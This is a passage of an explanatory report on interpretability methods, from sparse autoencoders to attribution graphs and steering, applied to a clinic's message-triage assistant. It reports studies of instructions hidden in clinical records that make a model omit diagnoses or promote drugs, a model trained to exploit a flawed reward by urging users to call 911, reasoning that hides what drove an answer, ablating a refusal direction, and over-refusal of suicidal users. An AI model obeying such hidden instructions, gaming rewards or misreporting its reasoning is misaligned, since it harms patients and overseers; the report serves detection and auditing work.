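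Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for finding out what a model encodes, comparing layers and sorting cases for closer study, but not for evaluating a model's safety. That restriction matters less if the clinic only wants an extra alarm that sends messages to a nurse. The probe then has to be accurate, but the assistant doesn't have to use the information the probe detects. An experiment on 400 triage cases, described under steering, addresses the separate problem of whether researchers can get a model to act on what a probe finds.

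### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the concepts someone thought to look for, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is supposed to list whatever concepts are there. The SAE has to be a separate network because individual entries of h rarely stand for one concept. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that models represent more concepts than a vector has entries by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

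The SAE takes in h, expands it into a much longer list z, and rebuilds h from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets negative entries to zero. According to Zhang and colleagues, z usually has 16 to 128 times as many entries as h, so a vector of 4,096 numbers gets a dictionary of between 65,000 and 524,000 features. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

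The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so most entries of z are zero for any given token. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z measures how active that feature is. The activity penalty also makes active features look weaker than they are, so many newer SAEs keep only the k strongest features, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

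These features come without names. A person, or another language model, reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and labels it with a guess about what they have in common. The features active at the word "tight" in Ruth's message might get labels such as "chest symptoms", "physical effort" and "minor illness".

Barez and colleagues list ways a dictionary can go wrong. Some features are dead, meaning they almost never activate. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of features can be dead. Other features split when the dictionary grows. A feature for "bank" may split usefully into features for river banks and investment banks, or uselessly into several detectors for the word itself.

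Absorption is more dangerous for a clinic. It occurs when a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a narrower one has taken over part of its direction. In the standard example, a feature for words that begin with S does not activate on "short" because a feature for "short" activates instead. A "chest pain" feature could fail on "angina" in the same way, and an auditor who watched only the general feature would miss a patient who reports angina. A probe for the same concept can expose the gap by responding to inputs on which the feature stays inactive.

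Features are also unstable. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Common, clear features tend to recur while rare ones vary, which is a problem for a clinic worried about unusual messages. If the supplier retrained the SAE after an update, the feature the clinic had checked might no longer exist. No SAE reconstructs h exactly, so the feature list leaves out whatever is lost between h and ĥ.

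Several studies in 2025 compared SAEs with simpler methods and found the SAEs disappointing. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on SAE features did worse than logistic regression. Wu and colleagues found that prompting and difference-of-means directions beat SAEs at steering models and detecting concepts. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with better scores on their own training measures were not necessarily more useful.

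These results make sense because an SAE is trained without labels. Its training doesn't push it to devote one feature to the clinic's definition of "emergency", whereas a probe is trained to match that definition. Barez and colleagues therefore prefer supervised methods when the researcher already knows the concept. An SAE is better suited to finding patterns nobody thought to look for, for example that the assistant's activations depend heavily on how polite a message is. Researchers also use SAE features to build attribution graphs, which trace a single answer through the model.

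### Disease categories in eleven open models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave SAEs a fairer clinical test than most by using the standard diagnosis codes that trained coders already assign after reading the record of a hospital stay. They took 8,617 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a public set of de-identified records from one Boston hospital, and sorted them by main diagnosis into 17 broad chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. They ran the notes through eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion weights, and averaged the vectors over each note. They used half the patients to choose features and settings and the other half for the results.

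At the best layer, the best single feature for a chapter separated that chapter's notes from the others with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A logistic probe reached 0.90 to 0.93 on ten of the eleven. So one feature often came close to the probe without beating it, which roughly agrees with the 2025 results.

The features responded to more than disease names. All ten of the best features for a chapter activated on its full notes, but on average only two or three did when the Qwen models received a bare label such as "acute myocardial infarction". On average, fewer than one activated on notes from a neighbouring chapter, and almost none did on sentences about sport or geography. This is encouraging for the message assistant because Ruth's message has no diagnosis label, but slightly worrying because it is far shorter than a discharge note.

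The researchers tested the chapter directions, without refitting them, on questions written by patients. In the Qwen models, the directions kept 45 to 86% of their advantage over chance. A direction that started with an AUROC of 0.90 would therefore fall to between 0.68 and 0.84, and the lower figure would be poor for a safety check.

The researchers also tested whether the models used the directions. Each model had to choose the right chapter from 17 lettered options while the researchers added that chapter's direction to its activations. In the Qwen models, this raised the probability of the correct letter by 4 to 8 percentage points. Random directions of the same size had much less effect, and the researchers also used directions from the wrong chapter as a control. In the Gemma models, the rise was between 0.1 and 1.9 points. The paper describes the effect as positive in all eleven models,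 but the confidence interval includes zero for two of the large Gemma models.

In one Qwen model, the researchers could read the chapter about equally well at most layers, but interventions in the later part of the network shifted the answer more than ten times as much as interventions elsewhere. A high AUROC at a given layer therefore does not show that the model uses the concept there.

Finally, a senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared pairs of answers without knowing how the researchers had produced them. The researchers predicted that the raters would prefer the answer during which the musculoskeletal direction had been more active. They were right 56% of the time over all pairs, which could be chance, and 76% of the time on the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activity. The study was small and covered one specialty. Its main limitation for the clinic,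 however, is that a chapter indicates a part of the body and not how urgent a problem is. Ruth's metoprolol and her chest tightness both belong to the circulatory chapter, although only the chest tightness is urgent.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens is the simplest way to turn an activation vector into words. The last step of a language model multiplies the final vector by a matrix W_U to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This works fairly well in late layers, but the list often makes little sense in earlier layers, which encode information differently.

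Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. At each layer they computed the Jacobian between the vector there and the final vectors at the same and later positions, and averaged it over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The scores are then

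softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The averaging is important. A Jacobian from a single prompt would show what the vector does in that prompt, while the average shows which words the vector tends to make the model produce in general, now or later. The output is a ranked list of words. In one example the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the copied sentence, "nine" appeared in the list at middle layers and "seven" at later ones.

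The researchers tested whether the lens words affected the model's answers by swapping them. They asked the model to think of a sport, found "Soccer" in the list of lens words, and swapped its component in the activations for that of "Rugby". The model then answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers then split each concept's full vector into a part that a few lens words could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

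The paper's title refers to a theory from neuroscience that the brain shares a small part of its activity with many processes at once through a "workspace". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the difference between planning a shopping trip and adjusting one's posture. Gurnee and colleagues claim a resemblance in function and take no position on experience. Dehaene and Naccache discuss consciousness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The clinic is interested only in whether a word's presence in the list, or its absence, is evidence about the assistant.

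A word's absence from the lens's list is only weak evidence that the model isn't using that concept. The lens words never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and the researchers found that a model could use a property without its name appearing. For example, Claude correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the list only when Claude was asked when the events took place. Similarly, an assistant might respond to urgency even if "urgent" never appears. The lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it only shows the next token.

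It also reads single tokens, so a drug name that the tokeniser breaks into fragments cannot appear whole. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by scoring whole phrases against an activation. It includes a useful check that keeps the candidate phrases fixed and substitutes the activation from another input. If the ranking didn't change, it would reflect the phrases and not the activation.

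### Models that describe activations

Other methods have a language model write the description. Patchscopes, from 2024, inserts the vector into a prompt designed to make the model describe its content. The model never learned to read vectors in that position, and the results can be garbled. LatentQA trains a model on many examples of a vector, a question about it and the right answer. Barez and colleagues warn that such models often take a shortcut by reconstructing the original text from the vector and answering from that text. If someone asked about Ruth's message, such a model might work out that the message mentions a tight chest and infer that it is urgent. The clinic would then learn how that model assessed the message rather than how the assistant did.

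Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, need no questions and answers. They consist of two models, a verbaliser that receives h and writes a short description, and a reconstructor that receives only the description and tries to produce h. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets out the training. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser's output is text, which has no smooth slope for training to follow, so it learns by trial and error and earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector ĥ comes to h:

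reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

A penalty keeps its writing close to its original style, since otherwise the pair could drift into a private code. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained such a pair on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds of 256 activations, with eight attempts per activation.

That reward doesn't require a description to be true. If the verbaliser writes "an elderly woman describes chest tightness and asks for a refill", the reconstructor may come close to h using the tightness and the refill, so the invented age would barely lower the reward. A false detail could even help, if the two models have come to use it as a signal for something else. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an early result by Chalnev. From a description, the reconstructor could pick out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time,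 but plain linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev concluded that the loop worked, but that this was little evidence of whether the descriptions were good.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a more demanding test, which checks whether descriptions reveal things the model can't or won't state when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. To make sure the knowledge was hidden, the researchers also gave Qwen the essay and asked it directly, using 32 wordings. The clinic could copy this control by asking the assistant directly whether a message is urgent. If the answer is as accurate as the description, the clinic doesn't need a verbaliser.

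### Tampered clinical records

*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) tests a natural language autoencoder on tampering that may not show in a model's answer. The researchers hid instructions in clinical records to make a model either leave out a patient's diagnoses or recommend particular drugs. The records were 50 discharge letters from MIMIC-IV and 19 medical images. The researchers hid each instruction in two ways, called A and B below, which gave eight tampered conditions. They also tested each record without tampering.

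After Gemma-3-27B answered, a publicly released verbaliser described the activation from layer 41 of 62 at every token of the answer. A second language model, without access to the record, then judged separately whether the descriptions and the answer showed signs of tampering. Even when the answer is bland, the descriptions can contain traces of the hidden instruction because attention carries information forward from the input.

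| Aim of the tampering | Record | Method | Caught from descriptions | Caught from answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out diagnoses | Letter | A | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Leave out diagnoses | Letter | B | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Leave out diagnoses | Image | A | 18 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| Leave out diagnoses | Image | B | 15 of 19 | 6 of 19 |
| Promote a drug | Letter | A | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Promote a drug | Letter | B | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
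| Promote a drug | Image | A | 18 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Promote a drug | Image | B | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 |

The descriptions did better in all eight conditions, and each difference was statistically significant. On untouched records, the judge raised at most two false alarms in 50 letters and one in 19 images. This partly addresses the worry that the verbaliser invents things, since a verbaliser that made up tampering would have done so on untouched records too.

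The exception is the sixth row. The model recommended the promoted drug in all 50 answers there, which made this the most successful attack on letters, but it was also the hardest to detect. Repeating the experiment on the letters with Llama-3.3-70B gave similar results. The descriptions revealed the missing diagnoses in 49 of 50 cases with one method and all 50 with the other, but they revealed the promoted drug in only 17 cases with method A and 6 with method B. The judge also flagged 6 of the 50 clean letters in that experiment, so method B's result for the promoted drug is no better than the false-alarm rate.

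Two physicians reread 234 of the Gemma answers without knowing which came from tampered records. Each agreed with the automated judge on about 82% of them, largely because most answers contained nothing to flag. In the two conditions where tampered images promoted a drug, the physicians flagged an average of 87% and 74% of answers, far more than the judge did and nearly as many as the judge flagged from the descriptions. A careful human reader would therefore have narrowed the gap between reading answers and reading descriptions in those conditions. Nobody checked the descriptions by hand. The judge's instructions listed the kinds of tampering to look for, and the researchers did not test attacks designed to evade the verbaliser or run a simple probe on the same records. Such a probe would need much less compute, since the verbaliser has to write a description for every token of every answer.

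A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to the clinic's problem. Gemma was given 20 harmless questions and 20 unsafe clinical requests, such as one to fabricate trial data. It refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with six. The verbaliser's descriptions of the request itself expressed concern in none of the harmless cases, 11 of the 14 refused cases, and all six cases where the model complied. For the escalation requirement, the equivalent of those six cases would be a description that mentions a possible heart problem, followed by a draft about tablets.

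### What a reading would have to show

If the supplier tells the clinic that a reading of the assistant's activations proves the assistant can recognise emergencies, the clinic should first ask which data produced the figures. Any method looks better than it is when the best layer, feature and threshold are chosen using the same messages as the final test. The choices and the final test therefore need messages from different patients, as in the study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues. The test messages should include emergencies that patients attribute to harmless causes, with several rewordings of each message.

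They should also come from places whose data wasn't used to build the reading. Both clinical studies used notes written by clinicians at the same Boston hospital, and neither used patients' messages labelled for urgency. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a drop when they moved from notes to patients' questions, which suggests that a clinic in another town, with different patients and writing habits, could expect some loss too.

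The clinic then needs error rates at the threshold it will use, not only an AUROC. Small samples leave these rates uncertain. Catching 49 of 50 cases, for example, gives a 95% confidence interval that extends down to 90%. At 450 threads a week, a 2% false-alarm rate on harmless messages means about nine needless flags, and a 12% rate means more than fifty. The reading should also beat simpler options on the same messages, including a short list of rules and a direct question to the assistant.

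None of this would show that the assistant's own flags depend on the supposed urgency signal found in its activations. To test that, the researcher has to remove the signal from real emergencies and check that the flags disappear, then add it to harmless messages and check that flags appear. Random changes of the same size should have little effect. The test has to use the clinic's own model because the results differed so much between Qwen and Gemma. If the test fails, the clinic can still use the reading as a separate alarm if its error rates are low enough, but not as evidence of how the assistant decides.

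These results apply only to one version of the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a verbaliser trained on one model still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, and explained almost as large a share of the variance. A supplier may therefore not need to train a new verbaliser after each small update. The clinic would still have to measure the sensitivity again, because this finding does not show that it stayed the same.

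## Tracing how a model reaches an answer

A reading can show signs of urgency in the assistant's activations, but a nurse who finds Ruth's message in the refill queue will want to know why the assistant left it there. She needs a causal account of which words mattered, what steps led from them to the output, and what would have happened if one of those steps had been different. Researchers build such accounts by changing something inside the model and running it again.

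### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect. The clinic could rewrite Ruth's message to say that her chest has been "in real pain" on the stairs instead of "a bit tight". The two versions should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Suppose the assistant begins its output with a label, and the probability of "urgent" is 10% for the original message and 80% for the rewritten one.

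The researcher runs the rewritten message and saves its activations. She then runs Ruth's original, stops at one layer and one token position, overwrites the vector there with the saved one, and lets the model finish as usual. Where M is the probability of "urgent", the effect of the patch is

recovery = (M_patched − M_original) / (M_rewritten − M_original)

If the patch raises the probability to 66%, recovery is (66 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 80%. Barez and colleagues warn that this measure becomes unreliable when the two unpatched runs give similar results, and that it can go above 100% or below 0%.

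Repeating the patch at every layer and position gives a map of recovery. For a 60-token message and a 40-layer model, that takes 2,400 runs. The map might show high recovery at the word "pain" in early layers and at the last token in late layers, which would suggest that attention moved the information between those layers.

Patching in the other direction, from Ruth's original into the rewritten run, tests whether the flag depends on the activations the researcher overwrites. If the flag disappears, it depended on them. If the flag stays, the result is inconclusive, as it is when removing a probe's direction changes nothing.

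### Building an attribution graph

Patching a whole vector shows where a difference lies but not which concepts make it up, since the vector combines many. An attribution graph breaks the computation into features and shows how much each one contributed to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one.

The main obstacle is the MLP in each layer. Its non-linear function can combine two inputs in a way that leaves no clear answer to how much each contributed. The researchers therefore train a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector from itself, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

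a(ℓ) = σ(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the MLP's predicted output. The function σ sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. As in a sparse autoencoder, training keeps most features inactive at any one token. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

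The researchers then adapt the substitute to a single prompt. They fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the model's run and add "error nodes" that correct the transcoder's errors. With these changes, the substitute reproduces the model's output exactly on this prompt. Because the error nodes guarantee this match, it is no evidence that the substitute works the same way inside as the model.

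With attention fixed and the MLPs replaced, features affect one another only through multiplication and addition. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Suppose a "chest symptoms" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "possible heart problem" feature, while "minor illness" has an activation of 3 and a connection of −0.4. They contribute 2 and −1.2, so together they supply 0.8. If the threshold is 1, the heart feature stays inactive, and the graph for Ruth's message would have nothing to pass on to a flag.

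Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Researchers prune it by keeping the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so people group similar features by hand and label the groups.

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing a group of features in that model, often setting them to the negative of their usual value, and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

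### A diagnosis, step by step

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about, and its most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure.

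Features for preeclampsia were active even though the word is not in the prompt. In the graph, their strongest input came from features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure, with less from the other symptoms. The preeclampsia features activated features for further signs of the condition, including the two likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, a plausible alternative, were also active.

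The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for further signs of preeclampsia switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. This is much better evidence than a plausible diagram, because the intervention could have contradicted the graph's prediction. It is still one textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against taking it as a reason to trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

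Another of their cases is more like Ruth's. A 45-year-old man is tired and short of breath, especially after stairs, and his ankles swell. He had blamed work and poor sleep. The model sensibly proposed asking about chest pain. The graph showed a clear route from breathlessness and swollen ankles to features for heart failure. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also made this answer more likely, but they received only weak input from the listed symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses. They also couldn't tell whether the danger of a heart attack had influenced it at all, which is what the clinic's escalation requirement is about.

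### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and they say that even in these cases the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. The companion paper by Ameisen and colleagues gives some measurements.

| Measurement | Where | Result |
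|---|---|---|
| The substitute's most likely next token matches the model's, without error nodes | An 18-layer research model | 50% of test prompts |
| Normalised error in predicting the MLP outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Input to important nodes that comes from something other than error nodes | One example graph | 80% |
| Influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt | The same graph | 61% |

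The 50% comes from a fairly hard test, since the researchers dropped prompts that the model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. The graphs predicted the effects of an intervention reasonably well a few layers later, but much worse many layers later.

Some of the gaps would matter a great deal to the clinic. The graphs take the attention weights as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why. When the model chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and left out how the model had picked 1945. A graph of a choice between "urgent" and "routine" could also leave out how the model chose.

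The graphs also show only active features by default, but a model may miss an emergency because a feature stayed inactive. Ameisen and colleagues address this by comparing pairs of prompts, much as in patching. Unusual text can also be hard to trace. On a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal back to its source. Patients rarely type that badly, but some of their messages might cause a milder version of the same problem.

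Later work has mostly made the method easier to use and extended it to other models. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, cited in *CLT-Forge* (2026), addresses the attention problem. *CLT-Forge* is a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features automatically and points to open-source tools for computing and displaying the graphs. A clinic that uses an open-weight assistant could therefore attempt a trace without its supplier's help.

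*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that take both images and text, using simpler transcoders that each cover a single layer. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator. In all six of that paper's comparisons, transcoders matched or slightly beat sparse autoencoders on the trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features.

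The labour required still limits how much can be traced. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and longer to validate it. The clinic has 450 threads a week, so it could trace an occasional incident but not every thread.

### Refusals of people who mention suicide

A correct account of what causes a model's behavior can still lead to the wrong fix. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) examines how models respond when someone discloses suicidal thoughts. A patient could mention such thoughts in a refill request, just as Ruth mentioned her chest. Refusing is the right response to a request for instructions, but it may leave a person in distress without support.

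The researchers gave eight models about 3,200 social-media posts from three collections. A separate language model checked each reply for refusal to engage and for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving a wrong helpline. Most of the eight models engaged with nearly every post, but Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, failed to engage with 21 to 28% of them. Even models that rarely refused often gave faulty replies.

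To find what caused the refusals, the researchers subtracted a model's average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. Although neither set covered suicide or self-harm, the resulting "refusal direction" predicted which posts Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B would refuse, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.93. When the researchers removed this direction from the activations at every layer, explicit refusals fell from 19–31% to under 1% in both models, while removing a random direction had little effect. These tests used a subset of posts with a higher share of ones the model had refused.

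So the models were refusing distressed people at least partly through the mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests. Suppressing that mechanism made the replies worse in five of the six combinations of model and collection. The table gives the results for the Reddit posts. For the last row, the model received a protocol written by clinicians for acknowledging distress, checking immediate safety and pointing to help, along with labels for the themes in each post.

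| Condition | Phi-4-mini: refused or deflected | Phi-4-mini: faulty replies | Llama-3.1-8B: refused or deflected | Llama-3.1-8B: faulty replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35% | 45% | 34% | 48% |
| Refusal direction removed | 19% | 71% | 0.3% | 72% |
| Clinicians' protocol added | 2% | 3% | 0.5% | 3% |

Without the refusal direction, the models also mentioned suicide or self-harm less often. The protocol needs only black-box access and by itself significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and collection. Giving the models only labels for what a post was about, without guidance on how to respond, increased faults in four of the eight models on the Reddit posts.

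The protocol weakened the refusal direction, but this explains little of the protocol's benefit. When the researchers restored the direction in Phi-4-mini while keeping the protocol, refusals of the Reddit posts rose from 2% to 10% and faulty replies stayed below 4%. In Llama-3.1-8B, random changes of the same size reduced refusals about as much as the measured shift did, so the direction may matter less in that model.

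Goel and colleagues also built attribution graphs for 20 inattentive replies, using three other, smaller models. In one graph, features for suicide risk activated features for crisis resources, but a separate pattern for supportive letters shaped the reply. This might explain how a model can detect a risk and still write a bland reply, although the researchers call this analysis exploratory. They tested the interventions on two small models, using single public posts, and a language model scored the results, so the study cannot show whether the interventions would help people in distress.

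### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the supplier lets the clinic see this reasoning, the clinic can read it in minutes without access to activations. But the reasoning is a useful account only if it includes what drove the answer. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, described earlier, both models usually left out the hint that had changed their answer.

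Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with its internal computation. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph matched the written steps. They also asked it to compute the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly, and multiply the result by 5, telling it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that it had calculated the cosine as 0.8, but the graph showed that it had got this number by dividing 4 by 5.

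Changing the suggested answer changed the reasoning to match, but did not change the result for the square root. The clinic could run the same test using text alone. Ruth also suggests an answer when she blames the tightness on a cold. If the assistant concludes "routine" with that remark and "urgent" without it, but its reasoning never mentions the remark, the reasoning omits its most important step.

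*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments. In one, researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after such changes, the model probably didn't depend on the reasoning. In another, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Ruth's remark about her cold would look helpful, so a model might not mention its influence.

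These percentages depend on the task and on how researchers count. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines a gap between what open-weight models acknowledge in their reasoning and what they acknowledge in their answers. A nurse who sees only the answer may therefore get a less complete account than an auditor who sees both. The paper also cites a 2026 study of how much the measured rate depends on the classifier used to decide whether a model acknowledged a hint.

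METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a more favourable view in a 2025 post, arguing that written reasoning can be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful". This is most plausible for hard problems, which a model may be unable to solve without writing down the steps. Flagging a chest symptom doesn't require a long calculation, so the argument is less reassuring for the clinic.

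For safety, the useful property is often monitorability, or how well someone reading the reasoning can detect the behaviour they are looking for. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors, and in which monitorability differed sharply between model families. Monitorability can also fall from one model to the next, as OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. A clinic that relies on reading the assistant's reasoning would therefore have to retest monitorability under the update requirement, even if the new model's answers had improved.

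*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses a model's internal computation to detect when its chain of thought misrepresents that computation. If such a detector worked on medical messages, the clinic could reserve tracing, which takes more work, for the cases the detector flagged.

### From one answer to every message

An attribution graph covers only one of the messages to which the escalation requirement applies. A new message changes the attention weights and the error nodes, so a graph for Ruth's message doesn't establish how the assistant handles another patient's message, or even a paraphrase of Ruth's. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how well a finding generalizes by repeating an intervention on many inputs and counting how often it has a meaningful effect. This is worth doing, but it relies on a sample of inputs and so has the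 same limits as ordinary testing.

A well-tested graph can show that the assistant has a dangerous mechanism, but even many graphs that show no such mechanism can't rule one out. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods found no problem, this would be only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because they could easily have missed a problem.

Some mechanisms apply widely. The same paper examines a model that other researchers had trained to write answers that a flawed scoring system would rate highly. The system supposedly gave higher scores to answers about the law if they advised calling 911. When asked about law schools, the model would list some and then remind the user to call 911 about any crime. A feature representing the scoring system's flaws was active in all 100 test dialogues but in only one of the same 100 texts without the dialogue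 format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the share of continuations that mentioned 911 from 42% to 6%. The finding would help a clinic whose assistant recommended 911 for reasons unrelated to danger. But even though the feature was active in all 100 test dialogues, it could still be inactive in up to 3% of dialogues overall.

Researchers disagree about how to respond to this gap. One approach, which Barez and colleagues call the ambitious programme, aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely. Its supporters can argue that only a nearly complete account would justify claims about inputs nobody has tried. Ameisen and colleagues took a step in this direction by studying connections between features that hold for all prompts. These connections were fairly clear for the addition of two numbers below 100, where the researchers could check all 10,000 sums. For most other behaviour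 they were hard to interpret, partly because many link features that are never active together. Handling messages to a clinic is much more like this other behaviour than like addition.

In the pragmatic programme, researchers start from a safety task they can measure and keep whatever method improves the result, even if the model remains mostly unexplained. By that standard, the clinicians' protocol in the suicide study is better than removing the refusal direction, and researchers can prefer it before they know why it works better. However, the task may be a poor stand-in for the real problem, a concern that Barez and colleagues list among the field's open questions. For example, a method that does well on social-media posts might do badly on refill requests.

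The clinic can't wait for the ambitious programme to succeed, but it could use tracing to investigate incidents. Suppose patching and a graph suggest that the assistant missed Ruth's message because it discounts any symptom the patient blames on a cold. The clinic could then collect or write 300 emergency messages in which patients explain away their symptoms, and count how many the assistant misses.

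## Steering a model by editing its activations

Suppose the assistant misses 60 of those 300 emergencies. If the clinic has white-box access, one way to correct this without waiting for a new model is steering, which changes the model's activations during a run. Steering is also a good test of inspection, because researchers try to change the model's behaviour using something they have found inside it.

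### Making a steering vector

The usual method starts from two sets of cases, for example emergencies that the assistant flagged and emergencies that it missed. The researcher runs both sets through the model, saves the residual-stream vector at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h for flagged cases) − mean(h for missed cases)

This is the same difference of means that can serve as a crude probe. In later runs the researcher adds it to the stream at that layer:

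h′ = h + αv

The strength α is a number she chooses, and a negative α pushes the behaviour the other way. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If flagged cases average (3, 1) and missed cases average (1, 2), then v is their difference, (2, −1). If Ruth's message gives h = (1, 3) and α is 0.5, the later layers receive h + αv = (2, 2.5) instead of h.

In a common version, contrastive activation addition, each pair of cases shares a question and differs only in the answer, so most of what the two texts have in common cancels out. The researcher still has to find a good layer and strength. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, first tries every layer at strengths of 1 and −1, then tries nine strengths at each of the nine layers around the best one. The stream's vectors vary in typical length between layers and models, so strengths alone can't be compared across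 studies. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the stream's.

### Clamping features and concept bottlenecks

A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of directions, and a researcher can steer by fixing one feature at a chosen value, which is called clamping. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, encode h as a feature list z, replace one entry to get z′, and decode the result:

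h′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec + (h − ĥ)

The last term restores the part of h that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Without it, passing h through the autoencoder would change the model's computation even if no features were clamped.

A concept-bottleneck model has named concepts built in from the start. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has a layer with 33,732 medical concepts. It computes an activation a_c between 0 and 1 for each concept c, in the same way as a logistic probe, and passes on a weighted sum f:

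f = Σ a_c e_c

Here e_c is a vector that represents concept c. An operator who wanted the model to give more weight to chest pain could set a_c for that concept to 1 at every token. The concepts get their names during training, so nobody has to guess what they mean afterwards. But changing a concept affects the output only if the rest of the model uses it, and the model may have learned to pass the same information another way.

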